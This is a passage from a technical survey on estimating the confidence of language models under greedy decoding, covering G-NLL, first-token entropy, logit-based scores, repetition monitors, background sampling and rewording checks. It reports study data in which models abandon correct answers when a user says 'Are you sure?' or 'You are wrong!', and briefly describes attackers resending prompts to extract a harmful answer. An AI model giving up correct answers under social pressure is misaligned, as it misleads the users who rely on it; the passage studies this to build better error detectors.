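Greedy decoding often gives a better answer than a single sample. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) compared the two on mathematics and knowledge questions, using six seeds for sampling. Greedy decoding matched or beat the average sampled accuracy, apart from differences as small as 0.2 percentage points. Its largest advantage was 2.8 points, for Llama-3.2-3B on competition mathematics problems. It beat even the best seed in six of the twelve combinations of model and test. The paper's explanation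 is that a single sample sometimes takes an unlikely and worse path, especially on hard problems, where the probabilities are more evenly spread.

Joshi and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about greedy reasoning, but they compare it with a more generous alternative. They report that LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct achieves 62% accuracy with one greedy answer and 73% when a problem counts as solved if any of 16 samples is correct. A user would benefit from the extra correct answers only if there were a way to identify them. The paper's captions describe these results, among others, as simulated.

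Determinism also prevents an attacker from succeeding just by resending a prompt. If a sampling model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer, an attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. If a deterministic model's answer is safe, resending the prompt never works, and the attacker has to search for another wording. But if its answer is harmful, every user who sends that prompt gets the harmful answer. If a million users send the same prompt, a sampling model with a 1% failure rate produces about 10,000 harmful answers, while a deterministic one produces either none or a million. This makes determinism most attractive for common inputs that the operator can test in advance.

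In a deterministic system, one run is enough to confirm that a fix works for a given input, whereas with sampling a clean run may be luck. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repetition is essential for regression tests (which check that a change has not broken something that worked before), forensic analysis and some kinds of reinforcement learning, but they object to making it the default for deployment and safety evaluation. An operator can serve users the greedy answer and sample the same prompt in the background, so that a consistency check again has outputs that can differ.

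## Confidence scores from the token probabilities of one run

The text from greedy decoding doesn't show the model's token probabilities, but an operator who records them can use them after a single run. Greedy decoding outputs "Canberra" whether the model gives it a probability of 0.665 or 0.999, and the recorded probability distinguishes the two cases.

To compute these scores, an operator needs either the model's weights or an interface that returns log-probabilities, which many newer hosted models lack. An operator who caches answers has to store each score with its text when the model first generates the text.

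The probabilities should also come from softmax at a temperature of 1. Software that applies a temperature of zero before recording the log-probabilities would assign every greedy answer a probability of 1.

### Deriving a score from the greedy text

One simple score is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens in the greedy output. Researchers had used it as a rough baseline for some time. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) gave it a theoretical basis in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* and named it G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood.

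The derivation starts from scoring rules, which penalise a probability forecast based on the outcome. A rule is proper if a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting the true probabilities. Here the forecast is the model's distribution p(y) over whole texts, and the outcome is a text y′ drawn from the same distribution. The expected penalty then measures the model's uncertainty about its output.

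With the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −log p(y′) and the expected penalty is the entropy of the distribution. Computing the entropy exactly requires summing over every possible text, so researchers estimate it from samples. Semantic entropy applies the same rule to groups of answers with the same meaning.

The zero-one rule considers only the most likely text, y*. The penalty is 0 if y′ is y* and 1 if it is anything else. Since y′ is y* with probability p(y*), the expected penalty is

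0 · p(y*) + 1 · (1 − p(y*)) = 1 − p(y*)

This requires the probability of just one text. Ranking answers by −ln p(y*) gives the same order as ranking them by 1 − p(y*), and computers handle the logarithm better when probabilities are tiny. Finding y* would still require a search through all texts, so Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter substitute the greedy text:

G-NLL = −Σₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the probability of the token that greedy decoding picks at step t. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95, its score is 0.105 + 0.693 + 0.051 = 0.85. The probability of the whole text is 0.43, and the uncertain middle token accounts for about four-fifths of the score.

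The greedy text is not always the most likely one. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A but 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding produces the text that starts with A, which has probability 0.30, although the text that starts with B has probability 0.36. G-NLL is then 1.20 instead of the 1.02 that the most likely text would give. This error can only overstate the uncertainty. In simulations with short texts and small vocabularies, Aichberger and colleagues found that greedy decoding usually came close to the best text. On real questions, a wider search improved the AUROC only slightly, while scoring a randomly sampled text made it clearly worse.

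The full expected penalty has a second part, which reflects how far the model differs from one that has learned the truth. Nobody can compute that part for a large model, so G-NLL leaves it out. G-NLL measures how spread out the model's own distribution is, and a model can concentrate its probability on a false answer.

### How G-NLL compares with ten samples

Aichberger and colleagues tested G-NLL on six models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, each before and after instruction tuning. The models answered trivia questions, school mathematics problems and questions from Google searches, either in a short phrase or a full sentence. The methods they compared it with, including semantic entropy, used ten samples per question, drawn at a temperature chosen on separate data.

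| Answers and how the study graded them | AUROC of G-NLL across the six models | Models for which G-NLL beat every ten-sample method |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, graded by word overlap | 0.79 to 0.84 | 5 of 6 |
| Short phrases, graded by a judge model | 0.70 to 0.73 | 5 of 6 |
| Full sentences, graded by a judge model | 0.56 to 0.65 | 3 of 6 |

The average AUROC was 0.721 for G-NLL and 0.707 for the best ten-sample method, a version of semantic entropy that only counts how many answers fall into each group. G-NLL's lead was statistically significant in five of the 18 comparisons. For the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, probably the closest of the six models to a commercial chatbot, G-NLL scored lower in all three comparisons. The gap was largest on full sentences, where G-NLL scored 0.562 against 0.600.

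A difference of 0.014 is small next to the effect of the grading method, which changed G-NLL's AUROC by about 0.1 on short answers. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), by the three researchers behind G-NLL and a fourth colleague, reports that the measured AUROC can have a standard deviation of up to 0.04 when a single judge model grades the answers. The researchers also looked for the grading rule most favourable to each method. G-NLL was among the top three methods on 38% of the question sets when they averaged over several judges, and on 69% under its most favourable rule.

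It is therefore safer to conclude that one greedy run is about as informative as ten samples, not more informative. This is still useful to an operator whose model decodes greedily, because G-NLL needs only one run, while the ten-sample methods have nothing to compare when every output is the same. Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that G-NLL did well on longer outputs in code generation, where running the code shows whether it is correct, so no judge is needed. No method was best on every kind of task.

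### Confidence at the first token of the answer

For a short factual answer, most of the uncertainty may be at the point where the model commits itself to a name. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, compute a score from that point alone. They skip spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", take the K most probable tokens at the first position that carries content, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. With p̃ᵢ for the rescaled probabilities, first-token confidence is

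φ = 1 − H / ln K, where H = −Σᵢ p̃ᵢ ln p̃ᵢ

H is the entropy at that position. Its maximum is ln K, so φ is 0 when all K tokens are equally likely and 1 when one token has all the probability. Gabriel and Wang set K to 100.

Gabriel and Wang compared φ with semantic agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that mean the same as the greedy answer. Three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each answered 1,000 questions from each of two factual question sets, TriviaQA and PopQA. The average AUROC was 0.820 for φ, which needed one run per question, and 0.793 for semantic agreement, which needed 11. The gain was larger on PopQA (0.875 against 0.839) than on TriviaQA (0.764 against 0.748). It was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, and Gabriel and Wang claim only that φ matches semantic agreement.

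The correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average over φ alone. For these questions, sampling ten answers mostly recovers information already in the first token's distribution. Gabriel and Wang did not test G-NLL, so their study does not show which single-run score is better.

The first token's probability can be a misleading measure of confidence in an answer. "John Adams" and "John Quincy Adams" begin with the same word, so φ can be close to 1 even when the model gives the two names similar probabilities. A split between "Canberra" and "It", as in "It is Canberra", lowers φ although both answers are right. In full sentences, the first token often belongs to a stock phrase. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found unusually high probabilities at the start of responses and attributed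 them to common openings such as "To solve this problem". A similar problem arises when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the final answer may only copy a conclusion that was nearly tied with another several paragraphs earlier.

The scale of φ can also mislead. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is ln 2 = 0.693, and with K = 100

φ = 1 − 0.693 / 4.605 = 0.85

A model that is equally likely to give either of two answers gets a score that looks like high confidence. The score also depends on K, and an interface that returns only a few alternatives may limit K.

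| Distribution at the first token | φ with K = 100 | φ with K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One token has all the probability | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Two tokens with 0.5 each | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Five tokens with 0.2 each | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Ten tokens with 0.1 each | 0.50 | 0.23 |

An operator who flags answers with φ below 0.8 would miss every even two-way split at K = 100 and catch them all at K = 20. Operators therefore need to choose the threshold using labelled answers scored with the same K they use in monitoring.

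### Using raw logits

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. If Canberra is the first of three candidates, logits of 12, 11 and 10 give it the same probability, 0.665, as logits of 2, 1 and 0. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan et al., 2025) argues that the level is informative, because earlier research found higher logits on inputs that resemble a model's training data than on unfamiliar ones.

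Their method starts in the same way as semantic entropy, by sampling n answers and grouping them by meaning. The uncertainty of a group C is

U = (1/n) · Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) · Σₜ (−zᵢₜ)

where i runs over the answers in the group, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i, and zᵢₜ is the logit of its token at step t. A lower U means more confidence. Suppose all five answers to one question agree and have an average logit of 20, while all five answers to another agree and have an average of 15. Semantic entropy is 0 for both questions, but U is −20 for the first and −15 for the second, which marks the second as less certain.

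Ma and colleagues separately examined the questions on which all sampled answers meant the same. These cases resemble deterministic decoding because agreement between answers doesn't help identify the wrong ones. The last column of the table gives the detection rate at a threshold that flags 5% of correct answers, calculated from the study's error rates.

| Model and question set | Share of unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of Semantic Energy | Wrong answers caught at 5% false alarms |
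|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 25% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 13% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 12% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 14% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 17% |

Semantic Energy's average gain is the 13 points that Liu cites, but it still misses most wrong answers. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it catches 12% to 20% of them, compared with 5% for random flagging.

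The figures may also overstate performance on a deterministic system. Ma and colleagues sampled several answers per question and averaged the score over each group of answers with the same meaning, which could differ in wording. With greedy decoding, all n texts are identical, so U reduces to the average negative logit of one text. Performance fell when they scored each answer by its own logits instead of averaging over its group.

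They also caution that training does not directly control the size of the logits, which behaves like a measure of confidence only because of how engineers initialise and regularise the network. An operator therefore can't reuse one model's threshold on another. An interface that returns only log-probabilities is not enough, because softmax has already removed the logits' overall level.

### Confident errors

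All of these scores miss errors that the model gives a high probability. If a wrong answer has three tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, its G-NLL is 0.03. The three-token answer with the uncertain middle token has a G-NLL of 0.85 and may well be correct, but any threshold that flags the wrong answer also flags this one.

*HACK* found that such errors are common enough to matter. Gabriel and Wang say that φ is not expected to catch them, and recommend adding retrieval, outside verification or human review where the errors would be dangerous. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for models that learned from consistent but inaccurate data. Semantic Energy addresses the problem most directly, but it only partly separates right answers from wrong ones when the model's answers all agree.

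### Repetition loops

A model can also get stuck repeating the same passage. Each repetition makes the next more predictable, so the token probabilities approach 1 and the text looks increasingly certain.

Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, examined a tempting way to monitor a text while the model is still writing it. At each step the monitor compares the chosen token's log-probability with the value expected for a sampled token and adds the difference to a running total:

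Dₜ = ln pₜ + Hₜ

Hₜ is the entropy of the whole distribution at step t. The expected log-probability of a sampled token is Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which equals −Hₜ, so Dₜ has a mean of zero for any distribution. The monitor raises an alarm when the total of the Dₜ values is further from zero than would be expected by chance.

The average is zero for good and bad text alike, because it only measures whether the tokens were drawn from the model's own distribution. In a loop, the chosen token has a probability near 1, so ln pₜ and Hₜ are both close to 0 and the total barely changes. To check this, Ettifouri's group built 100 artificial token streams for each of several kinds of text. The monitor raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams but only 42% of the loops, so its alarms are misleading as a sign of looping.

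Their replacement computes an alarm score aₜ between 0 and 1 from two signals, with a weight of 0.7 on word-for-word repetition in the recent text and 0.3 on sudden rises in entropy. It then accumulates the evidence:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(1 + λ(aₜ − μ₀)))

Here μ₀ is the level of aₜ in healthy text and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the total responds. The total grows while aₜ stays above μ₀ and cannot fall below zero, so a long healthy passage does not delay a later alarm. Statisticians call this kind of total a CUSUM, for cumulative sum. The "e" refers to e-processes, a family of tests that limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole sequence. That guarantee does not cover the version with the floor at zero, so its false-alarm rate has to be measured.

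On the artificial streams, the new detector caught every loop and raised no false alarms, but the group had built those streams to isolate this mechanism. It did much worse on real text. The group ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 100 school mathematics problems. With μ₀ set to 0.15, the detector raised an alarm on 93% to 95% of all runs. The average of aₜ in healthy runs was 0.23, which is above μ₀, so the total drifted upwards in almost every run. The group then raised μ₀ to 0.41, the 90th percentile in healthy runs. At this setting, the detector caught 46% of the bad runs from a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight, and 61% of its alarms were correct. Its false-alarm rate was about 20%, compared with the intended 5%.

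Loops were rare in these runs. More often, the model failed to finish. Among wrong answers from the compressed model, 49% hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, compared with 6% of correct ones. Flagging runs that hit the limit would have caught about as many wrong answers as the detector did, with fewer false alarms, but only at the end of the run. Both this check and a search for repeated passages need only the text.

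A second paper by the same group, *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026), scores overlapping windows of 64 tokens on six features, giving the most weight to repeated phrases in which the model's confidence has increased. After an alarm, the system deletes the latest stretch of text and generates it again with different settings. This raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 54.7% to 56.4%, but did not help on the harder Omni-MATH, where accuracy was 16.7% without the system and 16.6% with it. These figures measure detection and repair together, so they don't show how many bad passages the monitor found.

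### Why the running total drifts under greedy decoding

Both papers worked with sampled text, and the zero average of Dₜ depends on that. Greedy decoding always picks the top token, whose probability is at least as high as any other. If p_max is that probability, then −ln pᵢ ≥ −ln p_max for every token i, and therefore

Hₜ = Σᵢ pᵢ · (−ln pᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ · (−ln p_max) = −ln p_max

The top token's negative log-probability never exceeds the entropy, so Dₜ = ln p_max + Hₜ is never negative. It is zero only if all tokens with nonzero probability are equally likely, which includes the case of a single certain token. At every other step the total rises.

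In the Canberra example at T = 1, the entropy is 0.832 and the top token's negative log-probability is 0.408, so this step adds their difference, 0.42, to the total. If the average increase in ordinary text is 0.1 per token, the total reaches 100 after 1,000 tokens. Under sampling, if the steps were independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, chance would typically move the total by only about 0.5 · √1000 = 16. A threshold designed for sampled text would therefore flag nearly every long greedy answer. When the output falls into a loop, each token adds almost nothing, so the total stops rising.

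An operator could subtract the average increase per token found in healthy greedy text. With the assumed average of 0.1, a loop would then lower the total by about 0.1 per token, and a two-sided alarm might catch it. But predictable material such as tables and program code would also lower the total. This correction follows from the inequality, but neither e-CUSUM paper tests it, and looking for repeated phrases is simpler. A fixed seed does not cause the upward drift, because each token is still drawn from the model's distribution.

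### Longer answers get worse scores

G-NLL adds a non-negative amount for every token, so it tends to grow with length. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a G-NLL of 1.01, which is worse than the 0.85 of the three-token answer with the coin-toss in the middle. *U-Space* (2026) points out that the probability of a text also depends on how the model worded its answer, so it is not the probability that the answer is right.

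The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens. The long answer then scores 0.01 and the short one 0.28, which is the more sensible order. But an average can hide a low probability on one decisive token. If one of the 100 tokens is a date with a probability of 0.5, the average only rises to 0.017. Averaging can also favour long responses. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding* found that the average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the 20th.

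Researchers disagree about whether to divide by length. Ielanskyi and colleagues found it harmful in nearly all their tests. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and length-normalised ones for long answers, where raw probabilities become very small. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, report that a length bias remains after dividing. They fit a line that predicts the score from the length, then use the difference between the actual and predicted scores in place of the score. If the line is 0.2 + 0.02 · length, the three-token answer is 0.59 above its predicted score of 0.26, and the 100-token answer is 1.19 below its predicted 2.2. They found that this method improved results in translation, summarisation and question answering.

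Part of the disagreement may arise because length predicts errors on some tasks. In tests of systems where several models work together, *UMAS* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.663 for length alone, falling to 0.560 among answers of similar length. The full method reached 0.745 with summed log-probabilities and did worse with per-token averages. Removing the effect of length can therefore remove useful evidence. First-token confidence mostly avoids the problem, although for two of the three models on TriviaQA it still had a correlation of about −0.18 with length after Gabriel and Wang controlled for correctness.

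To check whether a score adds information beyond output length, an operator can compute the AUROC of length alone on their own traffic, then the AUROC of the score within narrow bands of length. If the score does little better than chance within the bands, a word count would work just as well.

### Setting a threshold

The AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers, but not where to put the threshold. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, an operator can take typical answers that people have checked and set the threshold at the score that 5% of the correct ones exceed. With 200 correct answers, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points from sampling alone, so the true rate could easily be 3% or 8%.

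To turn the score into a probability of being correct, the operator can fit a curve to the same labelled answers, usually the logistic function

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b · score)))

If the fit gives a = 2 and b = −2, a G-NLL of 0.85 corresponds to a probability of 0.57. That probability is calibrated if about 57% of answers with that score are correct. Calibration makes the score easier to interpret, but a curve that only rises or only falls either keeps or reverses the order of the answers. It therefore cannot separate a confident error from a correct answer with the same score.

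Thresholds need checking whenever the model or the kind of question changes. In their second paper, Ettifouri and colleagues recalibrated the same monitor on the same model for a different set of mathematics problems, again aiming for alarms on about 5% of healthy runs. The threshold rose from 11.4 to 47.7, so keeping the old one would have produced many more false alarms.

Errors in the labels also distort the results. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that if a share e of the labels is wrong at random, the measured AUROC is

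AUROC · (1 − 2e) + e

If 10% of labels are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Labels from a judge model can distort the AUROC more if the judge's mistakes follow a pattern, because those mistakes then favour some scores over others.

With deterministic decoding, the same input always gets the same score if the logits repeat exactly, so an answer near the threshold stays on the same side of it. If the server's rounding varies with load, scores still shift slightly between runs, and a near-tie between two tokens can change the text and therefore the whole score.

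### Asking the model for its confidence

An operator who sees only text can ask the model to rate its own answer, for example from 0 to 100. This takes little work, and even under greedy decoding it gives different ratings for different questions. Repeating the request gives the same rating, because the rating is also decoded greedily.

In Gabriel and Wang's tests, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.700, compared with 0.820 for first-token confidence. Results varied widely by model. Llama-3.1-8B's ratings reached only 0.614 on TriviaQA, while Qwen2.5-7B's reached 0.774, slightly higher than its first-token confidence at 0.772. *U-Space* notes that stated confidence is often too high, so a rating of 90 should not be taken to mean a 90% chance of being right unless the ratings have been calibrated on labelled answers.

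An operator with access to log-probabilities can instead ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability it assigns to "True", a method known as P(True). Ielanskyi and colleagues compared it with other methods and found that it did not excel on any task. A model that is confident in a false answer is also likely to rate that answer as true, so neither version solves the problem of confident errors.

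## Creating variation by sampling, rewording or noise

To make a consistency check informative again, the operator needs extra runs whose outputs can differ from the deterministic answer. The operator can sample tokens at random, reword the input, or add noise to the numbers inside the model. Users never see the outputs of these extra runs.

### Sampling in the background

The simplest approach is to serve the greedy answer, run the same prompt N more times at a temperature above zero, and compute the share of samples that disagree with the served answer:

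D = (samples whose meaning differs from the served answer) / N

D estimates how much probability the model gives to other answers. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) similarly suggests using high-temperature outputs only to judge low-temperature ones.

Comparing samples with the served answer can reveal an error that semantic entropy misses. Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Turkey?" and its first token is "Istanbul" with probability 0.4, "Ankara" with 0.3, or "It" with 0.3, where "It" always leads to "It is Ankara". Greedy decoding outputs "Istanbul", although the model gives Ankara a total probability of 0.6. D is about 0.6, which shows that the served answer is in the minority. The semantic entropy of a 60/40 split is 0.97 bits whichever answer the user received.

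The temperature determines how small an uncertainty the check can detect. A 60/40 split at T = 1 becomes 69/31 at T = 0.5, and a 90/10 split becomes 99/1.

| Model's split at T = 1 | Chance that five samples all match the top answer, T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 16% | 8% |
| 90/10 | 94% | 59% |

Sampling at a higher temperature reveals more cases where the model is uncertain, but it also produces more strange outputs on questions the model can answer correctly. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best on the TriviaQA and CoQA question sets. The models tested were much older than today's, so 0.5 is a starting point for an operator's own tests.

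Background sampling requires only the text of the outputs and some control over decoding. If the deployment uses a fixed seed, the operator changes it for each extra run. If it caches answers, the extra runs have to bypass the cache, but the operator can store D next to the answer and run the check only once.

Checking an answer against five new samples adds five runs per request. Checking a random tenth of requests reduces the average to half an extra run, but leaves nine answers in ten unchecked. The samples can run in parallel, but the user still waits longer if the service holds the answer until they finish. If the service releases the answer before then, the alarm may come after the user has acted on it.

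The method also applies to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), inconsistency between repeated runs predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.661 for GPT-4o on 100 questions. GPT-4o was also 9 percentage points more accurate at temperature zero, which is a reason to serve the temperature-zero run and sample only for the check. If the agent can send messages or change files, the extra runs need an isolated copy of its environment, or they will repeat those actions.

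### An audit of Apple's on-device model

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested Apple's on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is available to app developers. Its standard structured output is nearly deterministic. Developers don't get token probabilities, so they cannot compute scores such as G-NLL.

It was hard to tell from a single output whether the answer was right. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99 out of 100. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability and hedging. It separated right from wrong high-confidence answers with an AUROC of only 0.55. They then compared four signals from one output with the agreement among five samples.

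| Signal | Runs | AUROC on TriviaQA | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Ratio of hedging to checking phrases | 1 | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Both combined | 1 | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Length of the response | 1 | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among samples | 5 | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Length helped only on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, probably because the model wrote more on harder ones.

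Pandey and colleagues also built a filter that draws five samples and withholds the answer when they disagree too much. They tuned the disagreement threshold on separate questions. On 76 questions that assumed something false, such as the existence of an invented thing, the filter reduced the rate of confident made-up answers from 75.0% to 2.6%. This result is less impressive than it looks because the right response was always to decline or correct the premise, so a filter that withheld every answer would have scored 0%.

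The 103 ordinary factual questions are a better test, because the filter could lose correct answers there. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| With the filter | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The filter withheld 54 of the 59 wrong answers, but also 20 of the 44 correct ones. Accuracy among the answers that users would see rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, while the share of questions answered fell to 28.2%. Because only 29 answers remained, the 82.8% figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

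The filter needs five times as much generation, which uses more battery and takes longer on a phone. A service that also produces a greedy answer needs six runs. A looser threshold would withhold fewer answers but let more errors through. Pandey and colleagues audited only one model and did not record its version, so the rates may have changed with later updates.

### Forcing a second answer

Random sampling is not the only way to get another answer from the same prompt. Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding*, block the greedy answer and observe how easily the model switches to a different one. The procedure is deterministic:

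1. Generate the greedy answer G.
2. Start again from the same prompt. At each step, list the k most probable tokens.
3. Take the most probable token, complete it to a whole word, and measure how similar the new text is to G.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, keep the word. Otherwise, reject it and try the next token.
5. Stop when the answer ends or when no token on the list passes.

When its greedy answer "Paris" was rejected, the model kept returning to it, even using the spelling "Par-ee". On a question about the last US state to reintroduce alcohol after prohibition, it switched from Mississippi to Utah after two rejections. A classifier combines six measurements of the model's resistance to changing its answer, including the number of rejected tokens and their probabilities.

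On 3,600 TriviaQA questions, diversion decoding reached an AUROC of 0.747 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.785 with the 13-billion-parameter version. Semantic entropy with ten samples reached 0.719 and 0.721. Diversion decoding typically generated 3.6 times as many tokens as the greedy answer alone, compared with ten times for semantic entropy.

The comparison gives diversion decoding an advantage, because Abdeen and colleagues trained its classifier on 1,300 labelled questions from the same set, while semantic entropy used no labels. Diversion decoding also needs token probabilities and control over each decoding step, and they tested it only on short factual answers.

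### Rewording the input

The operator can also keep greedy decoding and change the input, for example by paraphrasing the question. For a multiple-choice question, the operator can rotate the options through every position and compare the text of the chosen options. If a model picks B in all four rotations of a four-option question, it has chosen four different answers.

Disagreement across reworded prompts measures sensitivity to wording, which is a different quantity from D under sampling. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2023) treats the two as separate sources of uncertainty. An answer with a probability of 0.6 can stay the same under every paraphrase if none of them makes the competing answer more likely than it. Rewording needs only text access, so it works even when a provider doesn't let customers set the temperature.

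Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, use one extra run:

1. Get the greedy answer to the question.
2. Ask again, but start the answer with a phrase such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Let the model complete it greedily.
3. Give both answers to a smaller model trained to judge whether one text entails or contradicts another.
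4. Subtract that model's logit for "entailment" from its logit for "contradiction". A high score is a warning.

In one example, the model gave a man's birth year as 1839. After the phrase "I am not sure but it could be", it gave 1845. The correct year was 1813, and the score of 7.64 flagged the answer.

Joo and colleagues ran text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model from 2022, on about 1,000 questions from each of two sets. People checked which answers were correct and whether they stayed consistent after the change.

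| Question set | Added phrase | Correct answers that stayed consistent | Wrong answers that stayed consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | "It must be" | 82.8% | 32.9% |
| HotpotQA | "I am not sure but it could be" | 87.5% | 45.2% |
| NQ-open | "It must be" | 88.9% | 40.9% |
| NQ-open | "I am not sure but it could be" | 90.3% | 43.3% |

Phrases expressing certainty exposed at least as many wrong answers as phrases expressing doubt, so changing the wording seems to matter more than whether the phrase expresses doubt.

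On larger versions of the HotpotQA and NQ-open sets, the automatic score with "It must be" had AUROCs of 0.746 and 0.723, respectively. SelfCheckGPT, with eight samples, had AUROCs of 0.730 and 0.681, and the log-probability of the answer had 0.739 and 0.680. An operator who can see token probabilities therefore gains little from the extra run on HotpotQA.

Many wrong answers stay consistent when a phrase is added. On HotpotQA, 346 answers were correct and 654 were wrong. With "It must be" added, about 286 of the correct answers and 215 of the wrong ones stayed consistent, so 43% of the answers that passed the check were wrong. Joo and colleagues tried to separate these wrong answers from the correct ones by how much the added phrase changed their probability, but the AUROC was mostly around 0.5, about chance level.

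### When rewording changes the question

A paraphrase can change the correct answer. If the operator replaces "capital" with "main city", the answer to the question about Turkey changes from Ankara to Istanbul, and the check raises a false alarm even though the model answered both questions correctly. Adding a phrase at the start of the answer avoids this problem because the question stays the same. For freer paraphrases, the operator can use another model to check that the two questions mean the same thing, which requires an extra call.

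Disagreement can also mean that the original question was unclear. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) rewrites questions by fixed rules, such as replacing a verb or noun with a dictionary synonym, and treats a large shift in the answers as a sign of ambiguity. For example, "Who won the World Cup in 2019?" has different correct answers for men's rugby, men's cricket and women's football, and a small change in wording may move the model from one sport to another. When the answers shift like this, the best response is to ask the user what they meant.

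*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) neutralises or replaces keywords one at a time and measures how the model's preference between answers changes. This can show which part of the question a wrong answer depends on, but the number of runs grows with the number of keywords.

The comparison step also makes mistakes. In one of Joo and colleagues' examples, the model answered "Rachel, NV" and then "Las Vegas, Nevada". The entailment model scored these answers as agreeing, although they are different places. The first answer was right, so the mistake prevented a false alarm, but it would have hidden an error if the first answer had been wrong.

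### Challenging the answer

The operator can reply to the answer with "Are you sure?" instead of rewording the question, and check whether the answer changes. This works with greedy decoding because the challenge is new input. *Ask Again, Then Fail* (2023) found that follow-up challenges still changed answers at temperature zero, and that lowering the temperature did not reliably make a model's judgements steadier.

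Models often back down when a user challenges their answer, even when the answer was right. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then challenged every answer in two separate ways.

| Model | "Are you sure?": correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
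|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | 14 of 169 (8%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) | 93 of 131 (71%) | 11 of 69 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) | 30 of 133 (23%) | 11 of 67 (16%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 (8%) | 12 of 127 (9%) | 14 of 73 (19%) | 18 of 127 (14%) |

If a monitor treats any changed answer as a warning, its false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers the model abandons. With GPT-5.2, a monitor that asks "Are you sure?" would flag more than half of the correct answers. The detection rate is at least the share of wrong answers the model corrects, because the monitor would also flag any wrong answer the model replaces with another wrong one.

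Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept its correct answers after "Are you sure?" but gave up most of them after "You are wrong!", while GPT-5.2 changed its answers more readily after the milder challenge. An operator therefore can't assume that a challenge that works on one model will work on another, or on the next version of the same model. Of the eight combinations, Gemini 3 Pro with "Are you sure?" comes closest to a useful check, with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of at least 23%. It requires one extra run, which also has to process the first answer.

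### Adding noise inside the model

An operator with the model's weights can keep the same prompt and greedy decoding but add small random numbers to the activations, the intermediate results that pass through the layers. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, justify this by noting that a model learns from limited data, so slightly different weights would fit that data about equally well. If models with these different weights all give the same answer, the data probably support it, but if they disagree, the answer may depend on chance details of training.

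Training many models would cost far too much, so Liu and colleagues imitate them. For each run, they draw a list of random numbers ε, each between 0 and a maximum α, and add it to the activations h in a group of layers:

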